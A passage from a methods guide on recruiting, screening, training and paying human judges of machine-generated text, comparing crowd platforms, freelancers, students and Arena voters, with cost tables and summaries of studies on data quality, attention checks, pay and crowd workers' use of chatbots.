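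Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the time people actually take. If judgments expected to take three minutes take five, a reward set at $12 an hour comes to $7.20 an hour, which is below the minimum, and Prolific will ask the researcher to pay the difference. She should time a few people before setting the reward. She also has to pay at least $0.14 to each person she screens out. Screening 100 people with a few quick questions to find 30 judges would add about $10 before the fee.

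### Comparisons of data quality

Several teams have given the same questionnaires to people from different sources and compared how carefully they answered. Peer and colleagues (2022) measured attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability. According to Prolific, its members were the only group to do well on all four without any filters. Co-author Ekaterina Damer co-founded Prolific, and she and another co-author, Zak Evernden, have written for its website, so the study's findings need confirmation from researchers without ties to the company.

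Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, provide some. They compared Mechanical Turk, Prolific, CloudResearch, the survey company Qualtrics and SONA, a system that many universities use to recruit students. They counted respondents as high quality if they did such things as pass attention checks, give meaningful answers and work slowly enough to have read the questions. Then they divided the cost of each sample by the number of high-quality respondents:

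| Source | Cost per high-quality respondent |
|---|---|
| SONA (students) | $0.00 |
| Prolific | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | $2.00 |
| Mechanical Turk | $4.36 |
| Qualtrics | $8.17 |

The students were free but took the longest to recruit. Mechanical Turk cost more than twice as much as Prolific per usable respondent. When respondents were tested on information from earlier in the survey, Prolific members were right 83% of the time and Mechanical Turk workers 52%, according to Prolific's summary of the study. The CloudResearch figure is hard to apply today because that sample appears to have consisted of Mechanical Turk workers the company had vetted, not members of Connect.

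Kay (2025) gave people pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other, and they did on Connect and Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, answers to the two statements were positively correlated in more than 96% of the pairs, according to Prolific. This can happen when some people tick the same box all the way down the page. Attention checks and reputation filters did not fix the problem. The crowd workers in SummEval showed a similar habit when they judged summaries.

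Attention checks may have failed because experienced workers had learned to spot the common ones. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) found that Mechanical Turk workers did reasonably well on the checks researchers often use, but most failed a less familiar kind. Prolific members gave the most attentive and reliable answers, and two other suppliers, Pollfish and Qualtrics, also did well.

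The largest recent comparison, *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro and colleagues, 2026), covers 13,053 people from nine online sources. It measured attention, effort, honesty, rushing, dropping out and how closely each sample resembled the American population. CloudResearch reports that Connect came first for response quality. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people recruited through Lucid and Forthright, which fill quotas by age, sex and similar traits, were closer to the population but answered less carefully. They attribute the less careful answers largely to the number of people answering on phones. The 2025 study found that attention varied between platforms but not between devices, so the phones may matter less than the kind of people who use them for surveys. Either way, researchers whose judges have to compare long texts have a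 good reason to require a computer.

The evidence that Mechanical Turk had become worse than the main panels is strong, because teams with different methods reached the same result. The evidence for choosing between Prolific and Connect is weak. The companies behind them each highlight a comparison in which they came first, and where both companies appear, as in Douglas and colleagues' study, the difference in cost is ten cents.

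These studies all tested how people answer surveys, without having them judge generated text. Someone who ignores survey questions will probably ignore a summary too, so the results are a good reason to avoid a source that did badly. They don't show that attentive panel members can catch an invented date or an awkward translation. Iskender and colleagues tested that kind of skill directly, on a German platform that none of these studies included.

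### Freelancers

Marketplaces such as Upwork, where Karpinska and colleagues found some of their teachers, let researchers hire named people. Researchers can read a freelancer's work history, ask for a teaching certificate, explain the task in a call and discuss difficult texts afterwards. Upwork gives freelancers a Job Success Score based on client feedback, the length of their contracts and other factors. A high score means earlier clients were satisfied, but it is not evidence that the freelancer judges summaries well.

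Upwork's fees suit small groups of judges. Clients pay a fee of up to 7.99% on all payments, according to *Client Marketplace Fee*, an Upwork help article. Upwork's *Contract Initiation Fee* adds $0.99 to $14.99 for each new contract. Upwork also takes 0% to 15% of freelancers' earnings. Three editors who each judge all 100 articles would need 15 hours in total and, at $30 an hour, would cost about $490 to $530 including client fees. Contract fees alone for 30 freelancers could reach $450.

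Hiring three editors costs about twice as much as hiring 30 Prolific members and gives a less precise estimate of the average difference between the systems. But the editors can check a summary line by line, so they are the better choice for finding factual errors.

Upwork's minimum pay is $3 an hour or $5 for a fixed-price project, according to Flexiple, a competitor. Few qualified editors will work for that, so the minimum is no guide to what a study will cost.

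### Managed suppliers

Some companies find the judges, run the task and deliver the finished ratings. TechRepublic names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the businesses that now supply specialist human feedback for AI. For this kind of service, Prolific selects experts, checks quality, manages the pool and sets a price for each project, according to its *Get expert human feedback, fast*.

A supplier of managed specialists suits a study that needs, for example, thousands of judgments from physicians, whom a researcher could hardly recruit alone. But she gives up most of the control. The supplier decides who takes part, may replace people halfway through, and has a commercial interest in the ratings looking consistent. Her contract should state how many different people will do the work and require proof of their qualifications. It should also require a code on each rating that identifies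 the judge, so that she can allow for differences between judges in the analysis. None of the data-quality comparisons included managed specialists, so she has little evidence of their quality beyond a trial batch.

### Students, colleagues and authors

Many researchers recruit students or colleagues, and some judge the texts themselves. These people are easy to reach and train, and often cost nothing.

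Many universities run a formal participant pool. At Carnegie Mellon University, students can take part in studies for course credit. Paid studies are also open to Pittsburgh residents, usually take place on campus, and must pay between $10 and $15 an hour. Working in person lets the researcher see where judges get confused, which no online panel allows. But students are a narrow group of readers. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* reports an average age of about 20 for college students and above 30 for each of its groups of Mechanical Turk workers.

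Prolific cites two studies that count against the assumption that university students are more careful than its members and therefore safer to recruit, though the company chose these examples. In one, the two groups performed equally well on a demanding memory task. In the other, members who failed to solve a physics problem had spent four times as long on it as students who failed.

Colleagues have a different weakness, because they often know which system the researcher hopes will win and may recognise its style even with the names removed. Researchers who act as judges themselves certainly know which system they hope will win. Both are useful for testing the instructions and finding ambiguous questions, but a comparison of their own system with a rival's needs outside judges.

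### Public voters

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has the largest pool of volunteers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in 2023. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer or a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site received about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in its first months.

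The operators turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single strength score. If system A's score is D points above system B's, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 100-point lead means that A should win 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead means 53%. The computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes together, so two systems that never met can still be compared through shared opponents. Separating closely ranked systems takes many votes. If only direct comparisons counted, detecting a 20-point lead with 80% power would take well over 2,000 of them.

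Volunteers judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while paid judges have to guess. But volunteers do little fact-checking. To test their judgments, Chiang and colleagues had experts judge a random sample of the same pairs, without seeing the models' names and with time to look up facts. The volunteers agreed with the experts on 72% to 83% of the pairs, and the experts agreed with one another on 79% to 90%. This is a good result for unpaid volunteers, but the sample paired GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, with two weaker ones. Judges agree more easily when one answer is clearly better, so agreement is probably lower for closely matched models at the top of the ranking.

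In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that the operators' rules favoured large companies. Several of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. The team found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points above the true score by luck alone. The team also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate in their experiment, though an LLM judge, not voters, decided the winners.

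The operators replied that any developer could submit versions for testing and that they had published this policy. They also objected that the critics' simulation of luck treated all the versions as equally good, when a company may be finding the one that people like best. Both can happen at once, and new votes on the released model would remove the part due to luck but not the advantage of tuning a model to the voters' taste. In one example of such tuning, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had adapted for conversation reached second place, while the version later released for public download ranked around thirtieth.

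Researchers can't submit a set of summaries to Arena for judging, choose the questions or the voters, or ask about accuracy and style separately. The site is useful mainly to developers who want to know which chatbot the public prefers, and to researchers who can reuse its published votes.

### Matching the source to the study

| What the study needs | Where to recruit | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
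| Ordinary readers' reactions to stories, leaflets or summaries | Research panel, at least 30 people with a few texts each | Panel members may differ from the intended readers |
| Coherence or relevance for a few hundred texts | Teachers or editors hired as freelancers, or panel members who pass a test | Three people's tastes can decide the result |
| Accuracy of translations or summaries | Professional translators or editors hired by name | Hide the system names from the judges |
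| Safety or accuracy of medical, legal or scientific answers | Specialists with proof of their qualifications, hired directly or through a supplier | Panel members report their own qualifications |
| Thousands of specialist judgments | Managed supplier | Ask for a code for each judge |
| A trial of the instructions | Students, colleagues or the authors | Keep these ratings out of the results |
| A first test of an LLM judge | Published human ratings | The texts may come from outdated systems |
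| The public's favourite chatbot | Arena | Voters check few facts, and developers can tune models to their taste |
| A repeat of a Mechanical Turk study | Research panel | Have the new judges score the original texts as well |

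## Screening and training judges

Some recruits will lack the skill or patience a study needs. Researchers can test them first, train them, check them while they work and remove some afterwards. Researchers seldom report doing much of this. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found information on training for only 18.7% of judging and labelling tasks, and on the judges' language proficiency for 24%.

### Qualification filters

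Qualification filters, such as a required country or a minimum approval rate, take little effort because the platform applies them automatically, but filtering by approval record did little to improve ratings in Karpinska and colleagues' experiments. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 1,000 completed tasks and over 95% of their work accepted. They still rejected 18.6% of participants, mostly because their explanations were vague, copied from the task or contradicted their own answers.

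Filters are more useful for choosing a kind of reader. *SRS-Stories* (2025) evaluated stories written for language learners. Its Prolific filters admitted only people who were fluent in a story's language but had a different first language, so the judges resembled the intended readers.

### Qualifying tasks

In a qualifying task, applicants do a small piece of the real job on texts for which the researcher already has good answers. For *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) needed people to find factual errors in basketball reports that computers had written from game statistics. Applicants marked the errors in a report that the researchers had already checked, and passed if they found at least 70% of the known errors. Thomson and Reiter paid everyone who took the test, including those who failed.

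Eighteen Mechanical Turk workers took the test. Ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed, of whom three accepted the main job. Paying people who fail is fair, because they have done the work, but it also lets people collect the money without trying.

The three workers each marked all 21 reports for $8 a report, or about $20 an hour, and together they found 418 errors. Thomson and Reiter's marking of the same reports was similar, which is better evidence of correctness than agreement among the workers alone. Even workers who pass a good test miss errors, so each text still needs several judges. For 117 of the 418 errors, only two of the three workers marked anything as wrong. The average worker found about 91% of the errors on the final list, and the true rate is lower because the list leaves out anything that only one worker noticed.

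All three workers regularly played or watched basketball, so the test probably selected for knowledge of the game as well as care. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) tested knowledge directly, requiring people to answer seven of ten background questions about a research paper correctly before judging a video about it.

*Bangla Key2Text* tested applicants by asking whether each text contained all its keywords. It hid 20 pairs with known answers among 100 pairs of keywords and text, and kept applicants who scored above 90% on those 20, which means at least 19 right. This test identifies people who read carefully, but not people who can tell good writing from bad.

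### "Needle in a Haystack"

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) put Mechanical Turk workers through a longer selection process to find reliable judges of summaries. Every applicant lived in the United States, had more than 1,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%.

Applicants first read definitions of six qualities, with good and bad examples, and explained the task in their own words. They then judged three summaries, answering yes or no for each quality, and the team compared the 18 answers with its own. The last text included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers. Workers who passed the check and made at most one mistake moved on to an endurance task of scoring 40 summaries in about an hour. Those who finished could do the real task, comparing the content of 120 summaries with reference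 summaries.

| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Took the qualifying task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished the real task within a week | 8 |

The qualifying test was strict and probably turned away many decent judges. If mistakes are independent, a worker who gives the expert answer 90% of the time would fail it about 55% of the time, and one who gives the expert answer 70% of the time would pass only about once in 70 attempts.

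After the test, the team didn't drop anyone for poor scoring, and workers left only by not turning up or not finishing. One worker who finished the endurance task had submitted most of it in less time than it takes to read the articles. Without that worker, alpha on the task rises from 0.396 to 0.454.

The whole process cost $514, or $43 for each of the 12 workers who passed and $64 for each of the eight who finished the real task. It was cheap partly because the qualifying task paid $1 for about half an hour's work.

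#### Agreement without evidence of correctness

On the real task, the eight workers reached an alpha of 0.534. The team gave the same task to 276 unselected workers, who reached 0.080. The comparison slightly favours the selected workers, because they each judged all 120 summaries, while the others judged about nine and had little time to settle on a standard. But when the team kept only the unselected workers who had done more of the task and had spent long enough to read it, alpha barely changed.

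The team also compared the selected workers' scores with experts' scores on 50 questions from the real task. The correlation was only 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is about as wide as a sample of ten questions would give, so the result is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to fairly good agreement. Scores from GPT-4, a language model, correlated with the experts' at 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

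Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't guarantee correct judgments. Oddly, workers who had matched the team's answers on the test later gave ratings that showed no clear relation to those of experts. One possible reason is that the test used yes-or-no questions about six qualities, while the real task was to rate how much two summaries overlapped on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers who use such a process should therefore compare the final panel with experts on the real task, using enough texts to get a clear answer.

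### Brief training

Clark and colleagues measured how training affected people's ability to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a passage, a task with known answers. This is not the same as judging quality, but it shows what people notice when they read generated text.

Each person read five passages of about 100 words, all of one kind (stories, news articles or recipes). Some were by people and the rest by one model, either GPT-2 or the much larger GPT-3 from 2020. Clark and colleagues used a power analysis to decide on 130 people for each of the six combinations of text type and model, or 780 people and 3,900 judgments in all. People chose one of four answers, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and explained their choice.

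Judges correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote a text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. In the GPT-3 settings, they answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, and agreement between them was close to zero (alpha between 0.00 and 0.05).

The explanations help account for this. In a sample of 150, comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content, although GPT-3 rarely made mistakes of form. People also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. For example, some took grammatical errors as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person.

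Clark and colleagues then tried three short trainings with 1,170 new people and the same GPT-3 passages. One added instructions about which features were helpful or misleading. Another had people practise on three passages and showed them the right answer and an explanation after each. The third was similar but paired each practice passage with a counterpart from the other source.

| Training | Accuracy | "Definitely" answers | Pay for the task |
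|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | $1.25 |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% | $1.25 |
| Practice with examples | 55% | 65% | $1.75 |
| Practice with pairs | 53% | 53% | $2.25 |

Practice with examples was the only training that made a statistically significant difference to accuracy overall, and the difference was not significant within any single kind of text. This training doubled the share of comments about content, from 25% to 50%, so people changed what they looked at. But their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, and alpha was at most 0.11 with any training. Clark and colleagues still recommend training with examples for small crowd studies, mainly because it gives people a realistic idea of how good generated text can be.

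#### More feedback

Three practice passages give judges very little training. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4o, and asked which one the person had written. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw the right answer after every pair.

Over 17 pairs, the group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group and didn't improve in the other. People without feedback did worst when they were most confident, with accuracy below 50%, while confident answers in the feedback group were usually right.

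The gain is about twice what Clark and colleagues found, but the studies also differ in language, model and participants, and seeing two passages together makes the task easier. The result still suggests that judges should practise on more than a few texts and be told the right answer each time. Such feedback is harder to arrange for qualities such as coherence, where the "right answer" is an expert's opinion.

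### Experience

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, got a far better result without any training. They hired people through Upwork to read 300 English articles of under 1,000 words, in five sets of 60. Half the articles came from American publications and half were written by recent language models.

Four of the people hired had never used a language model or didn't use one for writing. On the first set, they flagged 56.7% of the machine articles but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five people who often used language models for writing or editing flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and about 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles in the full study. Some of the later articles came from newer models, some had been paraphrased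 by the team, and others were written by a model instructed to disguise its text.

Experience alone doesn't explain this, because the team also selected the five by testing them. One came from the initial group of five recruits. To find the others, the team hired ten more people who edited machine-written text and often used language models. The ten took a trial of five articles that most of the initial group had got wrong, and five of them got at least four right. Those five then judged the rest of the first set, where four reached the required 90%, so six of the ten experienced applicants failed.

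The scores on the first set overstate the panel's accuracy because the team had used that set to choose the panelists. The other 240 articles were new to the panel, and the majority vote's only mistake was on one of those. Relying on a single expert would have been riskier. One of the five caught only 17% of the machine-generated articles in the fourth set and none in the fifth, but the other four outvoted that person.

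Other evidence suggests that only some kinds of experience help. Milička and colleagues found that how often people used AI didn't predict their accuracy, and one of the four weak judges from Upwork used language models every day, though not for writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, describes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised only 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones. Regularly writing and editing with language models may teach people to recognise how the models write in a way that other use doesn't, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes from only five experts and four non-experts.

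Russell and colleagues also paid for much more careful reading. They spent $4,900 on 1,740 judgments, about $2.80 each, and asked for a paragraph of explanation with each one. Clark and colleagues paid untrained workers $0.25 a passage. Some of the difference in accuracy probably comes from the longer texts and the extra effort.

Researchers who want judges of quality can copy the method of looking for candidates with relevant experience and then testing them. They should be more careful about recruiting the same kind of people, because someone who quickly recognises machine prose may also dislike it more than ordinary readers do, as the trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study did.

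### How many texts to give each judge

Judges need to read several texts to settle on a standard, as the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said, but they also get tired. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people's accuracy at judging news items rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30. This evidence is weak because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, about two each, but also a minimum of five per person.

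Letting judges take breaks is one way to address the problem. Russell and colleagues gave people a week for each set of 60 articles, which took six to eight hours, and let them save their work and return to it.

A limit on texts per person also stops a few people from dominating the result. Suppose 30 people make 300 judgments, but one makes 100 and the rest split the remainder equally. Differences between judges add as much uncertainty to the average as they would with only eight people judging equal numbers of texts. With a limit of ten texts each, all 30 judges contribute equally, which minimizes this uncertainty. Practice texts can be added to the ten and left out of the analysis.

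### Attention checks

An attention check is a question with a known answer that catches people who aren't reading. *SRS-Stories* included a story with its paragraphs in the wrong order, obvious grammatical errors and none of the words it was supposed to teach. It rejected anyone who scored the story above the middle of the scale on those points. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used hidden questions with fixed answers for 5% to 10% of each Mechanical Turk task, and rejected work that failed them.

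Attention checks can make ratings more consistent. In Zhang and colleagues' qualifying task, removing the 62 workers who failed the attention check raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. Experienced workers learn to spot common checks, such as an instruction to tick a certain box. A deliberately damaged text is a better check for that reason, and it also tests the skill the study needs.

The main argument against attention checks is that they can change who is in the sample. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) compared people with language models at working out what story characters think. It left out attention checks because earlier research had found that excluding people who fail them leaves too few young and less educated people, and that some people fail on purpose because they resent being controlled.

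The size of this bias depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose 30 of 100 readers have little education, and 30% of them fail a check, compared with 10% of the others. Removing everyone who fails lowers the less educated group's share from 30% to 25%. If 70% of that group and 50% of the others prefer system A, the overall preference for A falls from 56% to 55%. Keeping the 16 people who failed would give the correct 56% if they had read the texts, but about 54% if they had answered at random. In this example, removing them gives a slightly better estimate only if they weren't reading.

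Failing a single attention check is poor evidence that someone wasn't reading. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) says its own checks may have been too sensitive, and notes that only 26 of 564 participants (4.6%) failed more than one. Some checks ask people whether they paid attention, which penalises those who judge themselves harshly. Questions with an objective answer avoid that problem.

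Checks based on quality ratings can also exclude judges for disagreeing with the researcher. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019), which excluded 7 of 60 sessions for mistakes on obvious questions, warns against excluding people because their behaviour doesn't fit the researcher's hypothesis. In a comparison of two summarisation systems, a researcher who believes that A is better should not use "prefers A" as the right answer to a check. Her checks should contain faults that nobody could reasonably miss, and she should set the exclusion rule before seeing the results. She could also allow each judge one failure, and report the results with and without the excluded judges so that readers can see whether the exclusions change them.

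### Removing judges afterwards

Some problems appear only after judges start working. *Help Me Write a Story* gave its judges a tutorial and a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. After every batch, it checked each person's agreement with others and time per story. When someone's figures looked unusual, the researchers graded that person's work by hand, and they replaced about 360 responses from people who failed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large dataset of preferences between model answers, had everyone complete ten training tasks and removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

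Reading an unusual judge's work is safer than removing people by a formula. Zhang and colleagues applied MACE, a statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, to their 276 unselected workers. A lenient cut-off kept 19% of the workers and raised alpha from 0.080 to 0.380. The strictest kept 8% and raised alpha to 0.754, but left 12 of the 30 groups of summaries with no judges. Alpha rises partly because MACE keeps people who agree with one another, so the increase doesn't show that their judgments are more accurate. MACE can also remove people whose taste is uncommon, which is a serious loss in a study of what readers like.

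Removing judges late is also expensive, because the researcher has already paid for their work. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at $175 per remaining judge with MACE and $27 per judge with their selection process. The second figure excludes the $514 they spent on recruitment, which would raise it to about $91.

### An illustrative panel

The researcher with two summarisation systems wants 30 judges, each comparing the systems' summaries of ten articles. The numbers below are illustrative, although the 30% pass rate lies between the 13% in Zhang and colleagues' study and the 40% among Russell and colleagues' later recruits. She pays $12 an hour on Prolific, plus the one-third fee it charges universities.

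| Stage | People who take part | Pay each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute questionnaire on language and reading habits | 200 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Twelve-minute test, including practice with feedback | 160 | $2.40 | $384 |
| Main study: ten articles and one check, 33 minutes | 33 | $6.60 | $218 |
| Platform fee | | | $214 |
| **Total** | | | **$856** |

Of the 160 people who take the test, 48 pass. She invites them all to the main study, and 33 come back and finish. Three of those rate a badly spoiled summary highly, and their other answers confirm that they weren't reading, so she pays them but removes their ratings. That leaves 30 judges and 300 judgments.

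Screening accounts for about $565 of the $856, and each usable judgment costs $2.85, compared with $0.80 if she had opened the study to any 30 people. For $856 she could have hired about 107 unscreened people. With the variances from the earlier power calculations, 30 careful judges would give a standard error of 0.12 for the difference between the systems, and the 107 noisier ones would give 0.13 if each judged ten of the same 100 articles. Screening is therefore hardly worth the money if it only reduces random noise. It is worth the money when unscreened people share a mistake, such as overrating a fluent summary with the wrong facts, so her test should include summaries of that kind.

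She can save money by splitting the test. If a two-minute first part removes 60 of the 160 applicants, only 100 take the remaining ten minutes, and the test costs $264 instead of $384 before the fee. She can also invite the same 30 people to her next study, which would then need no screening and cost about $264 including the fee.

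## Pay, motivation and judges who hand the work to AI

Screening finds people who can read carefully, but they may stop doing so once they are earning a fixed sum per task. In the study of two summarisation systems, a judge earns $0.60 for comparing the summaries of one article, which should take three minutes. If the article has 500 words and each summary has 60, a judge who reads 240 words a minute needs just over two and a half minutes to read everything and another 25 seconds to choose. A judge who skips the article finishes in 55 seconds and earns about $39 an hour instead of $12.

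Judges who work quickly can still give sensible answers. They can spot a clumsy sentence or a repeated word by reading only the summaries, but they need to read the article to spot a wrong date. Payment per task therefore pushes judges towards the qualities they can assess at a glance, and researchers may mistake the result for a preference for fluent text. Karpinska and colleagues caught extreme cases of this by dropping workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story. A judge who takes 55 seconds over two short summaries is much harder to catch.

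Research panels still give judges an incentive to rush, because the researcher fixes the reward for the whole study in advance. Hiring freelancers by the hour removes that incentive but gives them a reason to work slowly.

### Paying more and paying differently

In the best-known experiments on crowd pay, described in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to put pictures in time order and to solve word puzzles. Workers on higher rates did more tasks, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they didn't feel better paid.

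The payment scheme mattered more than the rate. Workers paid only for completing a whole puzzle did better work, for less money, than workers paid for each word they found. A researcher could copy this by paying for a finished set of ten articles instead of for each verdict, as research panels already do. But unlike a completed puzzle, a complete set of ratings doesn't show that the judge did the work, because the judge could have filled it in without reading the articles.

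Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for accuracy improved proofreading if they were large enough for workers to notice, but did not help on tasks where trying harder makes little difference. Checking a summary against an article is much like proofreading, so a bonus for each planted factual error a judge finds should help. A judge's enjoyment of a story has no right answer to reward, and paying judges to match the majority would encourage them to guess what other people think, which raises agreement but makes the verdicts less useful.

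The bonus also has to be worth the reading time. Skipping ten 500-word articles saves a judge about 21 minutes, which is worth about $4.20 to someone who could spend them on another study at $12 an hour. A 50-cent bonus won't change the behaviour of a judge who cares only about money. Offering 30 judges a $4.20 bonus each would cost up to $168 with Prolific's fee for universities, compared with $240 for the basic study. Many judges read the articles anyway, so the bonus matters only for the rest.

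Paying for time spent is not a reliable alternative. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 165 American crowd workers sort political texts into categories. Workers who took longer did not agree more closely with the reference answers. All of them had passed attention checks, so the result shows only that time is a poor guide to quality among people who are at least somewhat attentive, not that rushing is harmless.

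### What workers earned and how requesters treated them

Hara and colleagues (2018) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks for *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. The median wage was about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more work. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks, doing work that requesters rejected and working on tasks they never submitted.

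A requester's estimate of hourly pay usually leaves out workers' unpaid time. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) paid workers 22 cents to judge whether each of five machine-written passages affirmed a conspiracy theory, which they estimated came to roughly $9 an hour. At that rate, a worker had 88 seconds to read a reference text and the five passages and answer five questions. Someone who reads quickly and already knows the instructions could do this, but would have no time to reread a confusing passage.

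*A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) examined language tasks on Mechanical Turk and what workers wrote about them on a forum, and found poor pay, missing instructions and tasks that nobody could complete. Some requesters rejected work in bulk when the results disappointed them, which lowered the approval rates of good and bad workers alike. This is another reason approval rates did little to identify careful judges.

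*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) found that only 14 of 703 language-technology papers that used crowd workers mentioned an ethics review. The share was higher in Mei and colleagues' more recent sample, but still small. Shmueli and colleagues argue that fair pay is not enough, because the task itself can harm workers. Judges of generated text may have to read abuse, false medical advice or, as in Levy and colleagues' study, Holocaust denial. Levy's team clearly told workers that the reference text described conspiracy theories, so that nobody would take it as fact.

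Decent pay is therefore easier to justify as fair treatment than as a way to get better ratings. It also gets people to finish sooner and makes them more willing to return for a second round.

### Interest in the task

People also work carefully because they find a task interesting or want to help someone. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) tried to use this motivation in *TuringAdvice*. They collected 200 recent requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as relationships and legal trouble. Mechanical Turk workers read the highest-voted human reply and a machine's, without knowing which was which. They chose the more helpful reply, then said whether the other was slightly helpful, unhelpful or dangerous.

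The team chose popular requests, presented the job as helping people, and gave workers a qualification exam, feedback and at least $15 an hour. Many workers said the tasks were fun. Even with these measures, three verdicts on each reply cost only $1.86 in total, or roughly $400 to evaluate one system.

The results were plausible. Workers preferred the best model's advice to the top human reply 14.5% of the time, and the second-highest human reply to the top one 41% of the time. But Zellers and colleagues didn't run a duller version of the task, so nobody can separate the effect of the workers' interest from the effects of the exam, the feedback and the pay.

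They also argue that the best judge of a text is someone with a stake in the outcome. If a machine orders dinner for you, you can judge it by whether you enjoy the food. Their own workers had no such stake, because they were judging advice about strangers' problems. Posting the machine's advice on Reddit would have reached the people concerned, but the team decided against it because someone might have followed bad advice, believing a person had written it.

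Volunteers on Arena come closer to this ideal, since they judge answers to their own questions. When the stakes are low, a paid study could let each judge choose ten articles from a list of 100, so that people read about subjects they care about. Readers who chose an article are probably more likely to notice that a summary left out the main point. However, some articles will attract many judges and others none, so the researcher may need to limit how many people can pick each one.

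Longer contracts give judges another reason to take care, because a freelancer with a week's work and a public rating has more to lose from a sloppy job than a panel member who will have no further contact with the researcher. Russell and colleagues hired their successful panel this way, but they also selected the judges by test and paid them well, so we can't tell from their study what the contract itself contributed.

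### AI use in writing tasks

A chatbot lets a judge finish quickly and still submit careful-looking work. The first widely cited measurement of this came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 each time they summarised a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words, and had 46 summaries after removing duplicates.

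To find out which of the 46 new summaries came from a chatbot, the researchers trained a classifier on two sets of summaries of the same abstracts, one written by workers before chatbots were common and the other produced by ChatGPT. The classifier was right 99% of the time on test examples. It labelled 21 of the new summaries (46%) as machine-written at the ordinary threshold, and 15 (33%) when the threshold was raised to 98% confidence. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

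The team also recorded keystrokes as a check. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled 10 as machine-written at the strict threshold.

These workers were writing summaries, not rating them, so the figure of 33% to 46% is not an estimate of how many ratings come from AI. Using a chatbot saves more time when the task is to write 100 words about a medical trial than when a judge only has to click a number.

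In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found similar rates on Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). About a third of 168 workers appeared to have used a language model for the same kind of summary. Some of the researchers worked for Prolific, which had no obvious interest in a high figure.

### Recent measurements

Estimates vary enormously with the platform and the task:

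| When | Platform | Work | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarising abstracts | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarising abstracts | 33–35% |
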